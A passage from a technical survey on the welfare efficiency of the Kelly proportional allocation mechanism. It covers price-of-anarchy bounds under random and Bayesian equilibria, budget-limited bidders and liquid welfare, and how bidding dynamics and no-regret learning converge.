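Buyers keep their marginal valuation above the price and suppliers keep their marginal cost below it, so too little is traded. Because buyers purchase less when the price rises, two suppliers are now enough for an equilibrium, and it is unique.

If marginal costs are convex and start at zero, the equilibrium surplus is at least 0.589 of the maximum. The worst case has two suppliers and many buyers. The guarantee rises toward 0.64 as the number of suppliers grows. In the instance that attains 0.64, each supplier has a marginal cost of $0.75s$ and produces 0.8 units at a price of 0.6. A buyer with slope 1 takes half of the total output, and a crowd with slope 0.6 takes the other half. At the optimum, each supplier would produce one unit and the buyer with slope 1 would get everything.

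The guarantee is therefore better when there are fewer buyers. For a single buyer facing many suppliers, the conference version of Kuleshov and Vetta's paper gives $\sqrt3-1\approx0.732$, but the full version gives 0.718. The Nash conditions support the lower figure, because if every supplier has the same linear marginal cost and produces $s\ge1/2$ at equilibrium, the ratio is $s^2(1+s)/(3s-1)$, which has a minimum of 0.718 at $s=1/\sqrt3$.

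As with elastic supply, the guarantee disappears if marginal costs are constant. When a unit costs nearly as much to produce as it is worth to the buyer who values it most, the surplus is small, and giving some units to buyers who value them barely above cost loses most of that surplus.

The table assumes that valuations are concave and nonnegative at zero, and that costs are convex. Each ratio is a share of the maximum surplus, except in the row on competing suppliers, where it is a ratio of costs.

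| Market | What participants submit | Further premises | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capacity | Payment | At least two bidders | 0.75 |
| Elastic supply | Payment | Marginal cost convex, zero at zero | 0.657 |
| Elastic supply | Payment | Marginal cost proportional to supply | 0.741 |
| Elastic supply | Quantity | Marginal cost affine | 0.667 |
| Elastic supply | Quantity | Marginal cost convex and differentiable, $m$ users | At least $2/(2m+1)$ |
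| Elastic supply | Quantity | Marginal cost convex, kinks allowed | No guarantee |
| Fixed demand, $N$ suppliers | Revenue given up | $N\ge3$ | Cost up to $1+1/(N-2)$ times the minimum |
| Buyers and suppliers | Payment or revenue given up | At least two suppliers; marginal costs convex, zero at zero | 0.589 |

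## Budgets, private information and randomised bids

The three-quarters guarantee assumes that each bid is a best reply to the others' actual bids. This assumption is reasonable for bidders who know each other's valuations or have watched the price settle. A company that bids only once usually knows its own valuation but has to guess its rivals'. It may also have less money than the capacity is worth to it.

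### Equilibria with random bids and hidden valuations

The earlier sections used pure Nash equilibria, in which each bidder makes one definite bid. Researchers also use these looser notions:

- In a mixed Nash equilibrium, bidders draw their bids at random and independently, and no bidder could get a higher average payoff with another bid.
- In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the random bids may depend on one another, and no bidder could gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed bid instead.
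- In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each valuation comes from a publicly known probability distribution, bidders see only their own valuations, and each bid is the best one on average given what its bidder knows.

Every pure equilibrium is a mixed equilibrium, and every mixed equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, so a guarantee for coarse correlated equilibria holds for all three.

Suppose user 1 values a link of capacity 1 at 1 per unit. User 2's value per unit is either 1 or 1/4, with equal chance, and only user 2 knows which. In the Bayesian equilibrium, user 1 bids 0.184, and user 2 bids 0.245 if its value is 1 and 0.031 if its value is 1/4. User 1 gets 43% of the link in the first case and 86% in the second, and average welfare is 0.946 out of 1. If user 1 knew user 2's value, those shares would be 50% and 80%, and average welfare would be 0.925. Private information raises welfare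 here because user 1, unsure of user 2's value, bids more against the low-value user than it would if it knew.

Caragiannis and Voudouris (2014), in *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations*, prove that every mixed equilibrium is pure when bidders on a single link have concave valuations and randomise independently. A bidder's expected payoff is strictly concave in their own bid, so a bidder who randomises between two bids would do better by always bidding the average of the two. The guarantee of 3/4 therefore also covers mixed equilibria.

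### Guarantees from a single deviation

The proof of the 3/4 bound replaces each valuation with its tangent at the equilibrium share. If the shares are random, there is no single point at which to draw the tangent. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) uses a different method that requires very little information about the equilibrium.

They call a mechanism $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for any valuations and any bids $w$, each bidder $i$ has some alternative bid $a_i$, possibly random, such that

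$$\sum_i u_i(a_i,w_{-i})\;\ge\;\lambda\cdot\text{(maximum welfare)}-\mu\cdot\text{(revenue at }w).$$

Here $u_i(a_i,w_{-i})$ is bidder $i$'s expected payoff if only bidder $i$ switches. At an equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so the actual payoffs add up to at least the right-hand side. Welfare is the sum of payoffs and revenue. If $\mu\le1$, adding the revenue back therefore leaves at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the maximum welfare. (For larger $\mu$ the fraction is $\lambda/\mu$.)

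For the Kelly mechanism on one link with concave valuations, the proof lets each bidder switch to a random bid between zero and about 0.31 times the value of their optimal share. This gives $\lambda=2-\sqrt3$ and $\mu=1$, so equilibrium welfare is at least 26.8% of the maximum, and the price of anarchy is at most 3.73. The bound holds for coarse correlated and Bayesian equilibria.

In the Bayesian case, a bidder doesn't know their optimal share, because it depends on the rivals' valuations. They can draw valuations for the rivals from the known distributions and bid as if these were the real ones. If valuations are independent, this works as well on average as knowing the real ones.

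Smoothness also extends from single links to many links allocated at once. The 26.8% bound still holds if valuations are lattice-submodular, meaning that having more of any resource never raises the marginal value of that resource or any other.

### The argument for one half

Caragiannis and Voudouris raise the guarantee for one link to one half, again for concave valuations. Here is a slightly shortened version of their proof for coarse correlated equilibria.

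Let the capacity be 1, let $o_i$ be bidder $i$'s optimal share, and let $W_{-i}$ be the random total of the others' bids, with average $M$. Bidder $i$ considers the fixed bid $o_iM$, which wins the share

$$s=\frac{o_iM}{o_iM+W_{-i}}.$$

If $s$ is at least $o_i$, it is worth at least $v_i(o_i)$. If $s$ is smaller, concavity makes it worth at least the fraction $s/o_i$ of $v_i(o_i)$, and

$$\frac{s}{o_i}=\frac{M}{o_iM+W_{-i}}\ge\frac{M}{M+W_{-i}}.$$

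In both cases the share is worth at least $v_i(o_i)\,M/(M+W_{-i})$. This expression is convex in $W_{-i}$, which has mean $M$, so its expected value is at least $\tfrac12v_i(o_i)$. The deviation therefore has an expected payoff of at least $\tfrac12v_i(o_i)-o_iM$.

At equilibrium, bidder $i$'s expected payoff is at least that much. The others' average bids $M$ are at most the average revenue $R$, and the optimal shares add up to at most 1. Summing over the bidders gives

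$$\text{total payoffs}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\text{(maximum welfare)}-R,$$

and moving $R$ to the left turns total payoffs into welfare.

With slopes of 1 and 1/2, user 1's deviation is to bid 1/9, the same as user 2, which wins half the link and gives a payoff of 0.389. Adding the revenue of 1/3 guarantees welfare of at least 0.722. The proof guarantees only 0.5, because it subtracts the whole revenue from the value of user 1's half instead of subtracting the bid of 1/9. The users' actual payoffs add up to 0.5, so true welfare, including revenue, is 0.833.

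In the Bayesian version, the bidder uses the average of $o_i$ given their own valuation. By concavity, this average share is worth at least as much as the random one. The proof also requires independent valuations, so that the rivals' average bids don't depend on the bidder's own valuation.

Caragiannis and Voudouris show that an inequality of this form can't prove an efficiency guarantee above 1/2. In the worst case for pure equilibria, one large user competes with many small users, whose bids total 1/4. Total payoffs are also 1/4 and the maximum welfare is 1, so $\lambda$ and $\mu$ must satisfy $\tfrac14\ge\lambda-\tfrac\mu4$, and $\lambda/\max(1,\mu)$ is therefore at most 1/2. Welfare in this example is 3/4, so the limit of 1/2 comes from the proof method.

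For one link with concave valuations, nobody had found a coarse correlated equilibrium with known valuations, or a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, with efficiency below 3/4. Caragiannis and Voudouris knew of no coarse correlated equilibrium in this game that wasn't pure, and left open whether one exists.

They did find a worse case when private valuations are combined with correlated bids. User 1's value per unit is 1 with probability 0.67 and almost zero otherwise. User 2's is 0.29 with probability 0.76 and almost zero otherwise. When both have their higher valuation, they bid 0.107 and 0.151 respectively, so user 2 gets most of the link. In all other cases both bid almost nothing. A user who left this arrangement would have to choose one bid without knowing which case applied, so they would often overpay. The efficiency ratio is 0.715.

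### More than one resource

With several resources, private information can cause a severe loss of efficiency. Christodoulou and colleagues consider two users and $m$ resources, each with its own Kelly mechanism. User 1 needs all the resources in equal amounts, so their valuation is the smallest of their $m$ shares. User 2 wants only one resource, chosen at random, and values it at $1/\sqrt m$ per unit. Both valuations are concave.

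When $m=100$, user 1 has to bid on all 100 resources because user 2 might want any of them. In equilibrium, user 1 bids 0.0008 on each resource, while user 2 bids 0.0083 on just one and gets 10/11 of it. User 1 gets the remaining 1/11, which makes the other 99 resources nearly useless to them. Welfare is 0.18, but it would be 1 if user 1 had all the resources. If user 1 knew which resource was contested, they would win 10/11 of it and welfare would be 0.92. In general, the price of anarchy is at least $\sqrt m/2$.

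The problem is that user 1's resources are worth more together than apart. Christodoulou and colleagues exclude this by assuming subadditive valuations, under which two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. They prove that the price of anarchy is then at most 2 for coarse correlated and Bayesian equilibria, with any number of resources. The proof uses a random deviation in which a bidder draws a sample of the rivals' bids and, for each resource, bids the sampled total multiplied by the bidder's own optimal share. Swapping the sample and the real bids gives an equally likely case, and the shares won in the two cases add up to at least the optimal share. By subadditivity, the bidder's average value is then at least half the value of the optimal share.

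This bound of 2 is tight, even for pure equilibria on one link. Suppose user 1 values any part of the link at about 1 and the whole link at 2, and user 2 values it at almost nothing but still bids a tiny amount. No finite bid gets user 1 the whole link, so welfare stays near 1 instead of 2. Christodoulou and colleagues show that for subadditive valuations over many resources, no mechanism with a reasonably small set of possible bids can guarantee more than half the optimal welfare, at least at approximate mixed equilibria.

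| Equilibrium | Valuations | Resources | Price of anarchy | Tight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure or mixed Nash | Concave | One | 4/3 | Yes |
| Coarse correlated | Concave | One | At most 2 | Not known to be |
| Bayesian Nash | Concave | One | At most 2 | Not known to be |
| Coarse correlated or Bayesian Nash | Subadditive | Any number | 2 | Yes |
| Bayesian Nash | Concave | $m$ | At least $\sqrt m/2$ | No constant bound exists |

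### When the keenest bidder has little money

Now suppose that bidder $i$ can't pay more than a budget $B_i$. User 1 values a link of capacity 1 at 100 per unit but has only 0.01 to spend. User 2 values it at 1 per unit and has plenty of money. User 1 bids the full 0.01, user 2's best reply is 0.09, and user 1 gets a tenth of the link. Welfare is 10.9 out of a possible 100. If we lower user 1's budget and raise user 1's valuation, the ratio of actual to optimal welfare gets as close to zero as we like.

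Changing the mechanism doesn't help much. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (Dobzinski and Paes Leme, 2013) recounts a known result that no truthful auction can guarantee more than $1/n$ of the maximum welfare for $n$ bidders with budgets, even if the auctioneer knows the budgets. Giving the resource for free to a randomly chosen bidder already achieves $1/n$. Once valuations are far above budgets, a bidder can claim an even higher valuation without paying more.

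Dobzinski and Paes Leme therefore propose a different measure, liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's valuation only up to their budget:

$$\sum_i\min\{v_i(x_i),\,B_i\}.$$

This is the most that a seller who knew everything could charge for the allocation. Syrgkanis and Tardos independently introduced the same measure under the name effective welfare. (When shares are random, the papers on the Kelly mechanism average each bidder's value first and then apply the cap.)

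In the example, user 1's tenth of the link is worth 10 but adds only 0.01 to liquid welfare, and user 2's part adds 0.9, for a total of 0.91. The maximum is 1.01, reached by giving user 1 a ten-thousandth of the link and user 2 the rest, so the liquid welfare ratio is about 0.90.

### What the Kelly mechanism guarantees with budgets

Syrgkanis and Tardos proved that ordinary welfare at equilibrium is at least 26.8% of the maximum liquid welfare, and Caragiannis and Voudouris improved this to one half in 2014. These bounds are weaker than they look, because ordinary welfare includes value above the players' budgets, which liquid welfare leaves out. In the example, they would compare an ordinary welfare of 10.9 with a maximum liquid welfare of 1.01.

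To compare the liquid welfare at equilibrium with the optimal liquid welfare, the proof uses a slightly smaller deviating bid, $\mu o_iM$ with $\mu$ below 1. The steps used above then show that this bid wins a share worth at least $\mu/(1+\mu)$ of $v_i(o_i)$ on average. If the bid exceeds the bidder's budget, the inequality we need still holds because its right-hand side is negative. Bidders whose equilibrium value exceeds their budget already contribute as much as they can to liquid welfare. The proof uses a fraction $\mu$ of their contribution to cover their payments, which leaves $1-\mu$. The guarantee is the smaller of $\mu/(1+\mu)$ and $1-\mu$. Both equal 0.382 at $\mu=0.618$, so the price of anarchy is at most 2.618.

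Christodoulou and colleagues first proved the bound of 2.618 for coarse correlated equilibria with subadditive valuations and any number of resources, and for Bayesian equilibria with concave valuations and one resource. The 2014 paper had reached 2.78 by using the same bid with a weaker estimate of what it wins. Neither bound was known to be tight in 2017. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) gives exact liquid welfare bounds at coarse correlated equilibria for several other auctions, such as 2.188 for multi-unit auctions where winners pay their own bids, but not for the Kelly mechanism.

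For pure equilibria on one link with concave valuations, the answer is exactly 2. Caragiannis and Voudouris proved this in 2017 by working out what the worst case looks like. All bidders but one spend their whole budgets, and their valuations reach those budgets even without any capacity. The remaining bidder has unlimited money and a linear valuation with slope $\lambda$. If the others pay $P$ in total and the unlimited bidder gets a share $x$, the ratio of maximum to actual liquid welfare is

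$$\frac{P+\lambda}{P+\lambda x}.$$

Under the Kelly rule $\lambda=p/(1-x)$ and $P=p(1-x)$, so the ratio is $2-x^2/(1-x+x^2)$, which approaches 2 as $x$ goes to zero. In this limit, the others pay $p$ for the link but their use of it adds nothing to liquid welfare, while a bidder who values it at $p$ per unit gets almost none of it.

The ratio of maximum to equilibrium liquid welfare can come just as close to 2 when valuations start at zero. In the 2014 paper's example, user 1 values capacity at 1 per unit and has a budget of 0.083, while user 2 values it at 0.1 per unit and has no budget limit. User 1 spends the whole budget and gets 91% of the link, although about 8% would be enough for user 1's value to reach the budget. Liquid welfare is 0.092, which is 53% of the maximum of 0.174, and this share falls towards half as user 2's valuation shrinks.

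### A limit for every mechanism

No mechanism can do much better without access to the budgets. Suppose two users with unlimited money each value a link at 1 per unit. Under the Kelly rule, each bids 1/4 and gets half. Now suppose user 2 instead has a budget of 1/2 and a valuation of $\tfrac12+x$. The added 1/2 doesn't depend on the capacity received, so user 2 has no reason to bid differently and can still afford the bid. Liquid welfare is 1. But user 2 would contribute 1/2 to liquid welfare even with no capacity, so giving the whole link to user 1 would yield 3/2.

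The same change works for any mechanism and any number $n$ of bidders, and Caragiannis and Voudouris conclude that the price of anarchy for liquid welfare is at least $2-1/n$. This bound still holds if bidders submit several numbers or declare their budgets, because the same declarations remain an equilibrium. If the manager actually knows the budgets, the lower bound drops to 4/3, but whether any mechanism with this knowledge beats $2-1/n$ is an open question.

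The limit applies to the ESPA rules and scalar VCG, which can be fully efficient without budgets. Some of them do far worse than the limit. Suppose two users both value a link at 1 per unit, and user 2 has only 0.05 to spend. Under the logarithmic rule, it is an equilibrium for user 1 to name 0.01 and user 2 to name 0.99, because their bids sum to 1, which is each user's marginal valuation. User 2 gets 99% of the link for a payment of 0.046 because of the volume discount. Liquid welfare is 0.06 out of 1, and a smaller budget can lower it further. Under the Kelly rule, user 2 would spend the full 0.05 on 22% of the link, and liquid welfare would be 0.83.

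The Sanghavi-Hajek rule beats the Kelly mechanism when bidders have unlimited money, but its worst ratio is 3 when budgets are limited. If one large rival bids $P$, a newcomer who makes a small bid pays $2P$ per unit, compared with $P$ under the Kelly rule. A newcomer with unlimited money and a valuation just below $2P$ therefore stays out, and the ratio is $(P+2P)/P$.

For any rule with a single price, the newcomer pays $p$ per unit and the others pay $p$ in total, so the ratio can again reach 2. This answers, for pure equilibria on one link, the question about budgets that Caragiannis and colleagues left open. With the α-proportional mechanism's Nash condition, the 2017 formula gives the ratio

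$$\frac{(2-x)(1-x)+\alpha x}{1-x+\alpha x^2},$$

which is 2 at $x=0$ and never higher for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A small $\alpha$, which removes nearly all the loss without budgets, therefore does nothing for the worst case with them.

Doing better requires cheaper entry. For two bidders, Caragiannis and Voudouris set the ratio equal to a constant and solved the resulting differential equation for the allocation rule. If bidders pay their own bids and $r$ is the lower bid divided by the higher one, the lower bidder gets

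$$\frac1\beta\left(1-e^{-\beta r/(\beta-1)}\right),\qquad \beta\approx1.792.$$

Bids of 2 and 1 lead to shares of 62% and 38%, which are closer together than under the Kelly rule. The worst-case ratio is 1.792, and no other concave allocation rule can lower it when two bidders pay their own bids. A second rule charges each bidder their own number divided by their rival's and lowers the ratio to at most 1.529, close to the limit of 3/2.

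These figures need qualifying because the 2017 paper gives a lone bidder the whole link for free under every rule, which would allow bluffing even under the Kelly rule. For rules where bidders pay their own bids, charging the lone bidder as well solves the problem. The second rule can't be fixed this way, because calculating a lone bidder's payment would require dividing by zero. If user 2 names a positive number and user 1 names zero, user 2 gets the link for free. If user 1 values the link at 1 per unit, any share would cost about twice what it is worth to them, so they stay out even if user 2 hardly values the link. The figure of 1.529 therefore covers only equilibria in which both users take part.

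### Is liquid welfare the right yardstick?

Dobzinski and Paes Leme raise the main objection to liquid welfare themselves. They write that if the resource were hospital beds or access to doctors, it would be "morally repugnant" to favour patients by their ability to pay. Liquid welfare does this, since it gives no weight to a patient with no money, however ill they are.

They reply that the measure suits some markets and not others. In internet advertising, for instance, the seller wants both efficiency and revenue, and advertisers with more money keep the market healthy. A seller there can reasonably consider the funds bidders have now and ignore what they might later earn from what they win. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (2022) adds an interpretation from welfare economics. If a bidder with budget $B$ is given something worth $v$, the most money that could then be taken from them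 without leaving them worse off than before is the smaller of $B$ and $v$, which is the bidder's contribution to liquid welfare.

Pareto efficiency, the older alternative, requires that no change could make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. An outcome either passes this test or fails it, so it can't be used to distinguish a mechanism that loses a tenth of the value from one that loses half.

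The reply is convincing for advertising, but it depends on why the budget is small. Suppose user 1, with a valuation of 100 per unit and a budget of 0.01, is a new firm that can't get a loan. The firm gets a tenth of the link in the Kelly equilibrium, and ordinary welfare is 10.9. It gets almost nothing in the allocation with the highest liquid welfare, and ordinary welfare is 1.01. The equilibrium therefore produces more than ten times as much value as that allocation, although its liquid welfare is 10% lower.

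## Repeated bidding and learning

All the guarantees so far apply at equilibrium, but bidders may not start there. Johari and Tsitsiklis's 2004 model is static, and they wrote that convergence to equilibrium over time was not well understood. They saw some grounds for hope, because bidders can check for a better bid using only the price and their own bid. If the same users share the link repeatedly, each can do this after every round and adjust.

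### Replying to the last round's bids

In best-response dynamics, each bidder makes the bid that would have been best against the others' most recent bids. With a linear valuation $\alpha_i x$ and a capacity of 1, this bid is

$$w_i=\sqrt{\alpha_i W_{-i}}-W_{-i}$$

if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Take the users with valuations $x$ and $x/2$, and let both start at 0.1 and update at the same time:

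| | User 1's bid | User 2's bid | User 1's share | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.100 | 50% | 0.750 |
| Round 1 | 0.216 | 0.124 | 64% | 0.818 |
| Round 2 | 0.228 | 0.113 | 67% | 0.835 |
| Round 3 | 0.223 | 0.110 | 67% | 0.835 |
| Equilibrium | 0.222 | 0.111 | 67% | 0.833 |

Near the equilibrium, if user 2 bids slightly too much, user 1's reply is too high by half that error, and user 2's next reply is too low by a quarter of user 1's error. An error therefore shrinks to about an eighth of its size every two rounds.

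With slopes 1 and $\beta$, the factor is $(1-\beta)^2/(4\beta)$ instead of an eighth. It is zero for equal bidders, and Ghosh and Goldberg (2023) prove in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* that the number of correct digits then roughly doubles with each reply.

Bids may never settle when users value the link very differently. Suppose user 1 values it at 6.25 per unit and user 2 at 1, both bid 0.25, and they take turns making their best reply. User 1 raises the bid to 1. User 2 then can't gain from any positive bid and drops out. User 1 is now alone and has no best bid, so Ghosh and Goldberg assume that a lone user makes a fixed bid. If it is 0.25, user 2 bids 0.25 again and the cycle restarts. Over the cycle, welfare averages 85% of the maximum, compared with 88% at the equilibrium, and it drops to 58% whenever the bids are equal. Similar cycles occur when the fixed bid is much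 smaller.

Ghosh and Goldberg found such cycles when one valuation is at least 6.25 times the other, and their simulations converged at all smaller ratios. However, convergence should fail for ratios between about 5.83 and 6.25. The factor $(1-\beta)^2/(4\beta)$ exceeds 1 once the ratio passes $3+2\sqrt2\approx5.83$, so even bids that start close to the equilibrium move away from it.

Convergence also depends on whether bidders reply all at once or one at a time. If $n$ bidders of slope 1 all bid slightly above equilibrium and reply at once, their next bids are too low by $(n-2)/2$ times the original error. With ten bidders, the error quadruples every round. Ghosh and Goldberg show that identical bidders converge if a single bidder, chosen at random, replies at each step. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* extends this result to bidders whose costs rise more than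 proportionally with their bids.

Bidders can also avoid overshooting by moving only part of the way to their best reply. If each of the ten equal bidders moves a fifth of the way, the common error almost disappears in one round. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024), in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, argue that gradual adjustment is more realistic, since a Bitcoin miner buys equipment bit by bit. They prove that bidders with linear valuations, however unequal, converge to the equilibrium if they move continuously towards their best replies. Their proof tracks the sum of what each bidder could gain by switching to a best reply, which is zero only at the equilibrium. The result also holds for small discrete steps, and for bidders who reply to the average of the others' past bids.

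### Learning without regret

Best replies are a rather naive way to bid, because they assume that the others will repeat themselves. No-regret learning makes no such assumption. A bidder's regret after $T$ rounds is the difference between what the best single fixed bid would have earned over those rounds and what the bidder actually earned:

$$\max_{w}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[v_i\!\left(\frac{w}{w+W_{-i}^{t}}\right)-w\right]-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\text{actual payoff in round } t).$$

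A learning method has no regret if, whatever the others do, this difference divided by $T$ tends to zero or below. Several simple methods achieve this.

*No-regret Learning in Cournot Games* (2019) notes that, in games generally, no-regret play leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium on average over time. For concave valuations on one link, the bound from the previous section then guarantees half of the maximum welfare. For linear valuations, Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav (2009) proved the much stronger result that bidders' average bids converge to the Nash equilibrium if every bidder has no regret. They also showed that simple best replies can diverge in this setting.

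In the long run, bidder $i$ earns at least as much on average as any fixed bid $y$ would have earned. The share $y/(y+W_{-i})$ is convex in the rivals' total bid $W_{-i}$, so $y$ would have earned at least as much on average as it earns against the rivals' average bids. Because this holds for every $y$, bidder $i$'s average payoff is at least the best-reply payoff against those average bids.

Dividing each bidder's payoff by their slope $\alpha_i$ and adding up gives a total of $1-\sum_i w_i/\alpha_i$ in any round, because the shares sum to 1. This total is linear in the bids, so its average over time equals its value at the average bids. The scaled payoffs at the average bids therefore add up to at least the sum of the scaled best-reply payoffs. No bidder can get more than their best-reply payoff, so each gets exactly that, and the average bids are a Nash equilibrium.

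The same steps show that average payoffs converge to their equilibrium values. Welfare is the sum of payoffs and payments, so average welfare also converges to its equilibrium level. The 3/4 guarantee applies to that level, though the bids may keep changing.

Bidders may not need to see the price. *Bandit learning in concave N-person games* (2018) studies players who observe only their own payoffs, with proportional auctions as an example. Its learning method converges in monotone games, which have a single equilibrium. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (2021) tests faster methods of this type on Kelly auctions with 10 to 100 bidders. In these auctions, the manager adds a constant to the total of the bids. Without this constant, the paper's measure of how strongly monotone the auction is would be zero.

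### Logarithmic valuations

*Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, from March 2026, moves beyond linear valuations to those of the form $a_i\ln x_i+d_i$, which it derives from wireless networks. If a virtual operator rents bandwidth $B$ for its $N$ customers and wants to divide it among them proportionally fairly, the bandwidth is worth $N\ln B$ to the operator, plus a term that its bid doesn't affect.

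In each round the operators bid for a new unit of the resource, within a minimum bid and a budget, and afterwards they learn the total of the others' bids. The authors compare four ways of updating a bid:

- Best response replies to the others' total from the last round.
- Online gradient descent moves the bid a small step in the direction that would have raised the last payoff.
- Dual averaging adds up these directions over all past rounds and sets the bid in proportion to the sum.
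- Regularised Robbins-Monro does the same but gives each round its own weight.

Gradient descent and dual averaging have no regret if the step sizes are right. Best response has no such guarantee.

The one-round game has a unique equilibrium, even with budgets, and bids provably converge to it if every bidder uses gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps. The steps must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with $1/t$. The usual choice of $1/\sqrt t$ narrowly fails the second condition. Regularised Robbins-Monro also converges. With dual averaging, an average measure of the distance to equilibrium shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, more slowly when the minimum bid is small.

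For best response, they prove convergence at a steady percentage rate if the minimum bid is high enough. With ten operators whose $a_i$ is 100, it has to be about 16. Convergence itself doesn't need this condition. The best reply to a total of $s$ is

$$\frac{-s+\sqrt{s^2+4a_is}}{2},$$

which rises with $s$, but less than proportionally. If all bids are within a factor of $k$ of their equilibrium values, so is every total that an operator replies to, and the new bids are then within a smaller factor. The worst error therefore shrinks in every round, from any positive starting bids.

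Linear bidders overshoot because they cut their bids when their rivals already bid a lot. Operators with logarithmic valuations raise their bids instead, because each additional unit is worth more to them when their share is smaller. With $n$ equal operators of this kind, an error shared by all the bids near the equilibrium shrinks to $1/(n+1)$ of its size in each round, so convergence is faster with more bidders.

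The simulations fit this. With $a_i=100$ for everyone, a minimum bid of 1 and a budget of 400, the number of rounds until bids were almost exactly at equilibrium was:

| Update rule, used by everyone | 2 bidders | 10 bidders | 20 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Gradient descent, shrinking steps | 37 | 19 | 20 |
| Gradient descent, fixed steps | 122 | 240 | 252 |
| Dual averaging, fixed steps | 195 | 311 | 330 |
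| Regularised Robbins-Monro | 1,682 | 2,291 | 2,361 |

Dual averaging with shrinking steps was still noticeably far from equilibrium after 3,000 rounds, but it earned about as much as the version with fixed steps. Unequal valuations hardly slowed best response, but they sometimes greatly slowed gradient descent with shrinking steps, which took 1,811 rounds in one case.

Convergence was less reliable when bidders used different rules. In groups of ten equal bidders, where nine used best response and one used gradient descent or dual averaging, that one bidder's bids kept oscillating. In other mixtures the bids seemed to settle away from the equilibrium. They were probably still drifting slowly, because payoffs are concave and a bid that no longer changes under gradient descent is already a best reply. Average payoffs still stayed between 0.64 and 0.67, close to the equilibrium payoff of 0.655,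 and best response did slightly better than the other rules.

The theorem that guarantees three quarters of the welfare requires $v_i(0)\ge0$, so it doesn't cover logarithmic valuations, which fall without limit as the share approaches zero. These results therefore don't show that learning preserves three quarters of the welfare. The bound in money still applies, so the welfare lost at the equilibrium is at most the largest bid.

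### Experiments with the α-proportional mechanism

Caragiannis and colleagues tested learning under their α-proportional rule. Their bidders use Hedge, a no-regret method for a finite list of options. Each bidder can bid from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A bidder keeps a weight on every bid, raises the weights of bids that would have earned more, and picks a bid at random in proportion to the weights.

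With five bidders whose valuations came from the same distribution, the most any bidder could gain by switching approached zero over time. Average welfare for such bidders hardly depended on $\alpha$. With ten linear bidders, for example, it was between 0.80 and 0.81 for every $\alpha$ tested.

The results were very different with one strong bidder, whose slope was between 0.9 and 1, and weak rivals with slopes between 0 and 0.1. Average welfare with linear valuations was:

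| $\alpha$ | 2 bidders | 3 bidders | 5 bidders | 10 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.948 | 0.922 |
| 0.25 | 0.956 | 0.898 | 0.901 | 0.877 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.831 | 0.847 | 0.807 |
| 1 (Kelly) | 0.829 | 0.718 | 0.639 | 0.504 |

Caragiannis and colleagues take this to confirm that a smaller $\alpha$ gives higher welfare. But 0.504 can't be welfare at the Kelly equilibrium. The best allocation gives the whole link to the strong bidder, for a welfare of about 0.95, and the theorem guarantees at least three quarters of that, or 0.71. Even if the strong bidder's slope were only 0.9, the guarantee would be 0.675, so the figure of 0.639 for five bidders is also too low.

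In a typical case, the strong bidder's slope is 0.95 and the nine weak bidders' slopes are 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.09. In equilibrium under the Kelly rule, the strong bidder bids 0.075, the weak bidder with slope 0.09 bids 0.007, and the others bid nothing, which gives a welfare of 0.88. At $\alpha=0.1$, equilibrium welfare is 0.94. Equilibrium welfare therefore differs by only 0.06 between the two rules, while the experimental averages differ by 0.42.

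The grid of allowed bids is one possible cause, because the only weak bidder who should be active wants to bid 0.007 but has to choose between 0 and 0.01. Another possible cause is averaging over the learning period. If the bidders start with equal weights on all bids, each gets about a tenth of the link at first, and welfare is only about 0.14. Caragiannis and colleagues don't report how many rounds their averages cover.

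Small mistakes by the weak bidders are enough to produce the low figure. If each of the nine bids 0.026, the strong bidder's best reply wins only half the link, and welfare is 0.50. Each weak bidder then loses about 0.02 per round, so Hedge may take a long time to correct the mistake. At $\alpha=0.1$ the same bids would do almost no harm, because shares depend on the tenth powers of the bids. A bid of 0.026 against a bid of 0.1 would win almost nothing and cost almost nothing.
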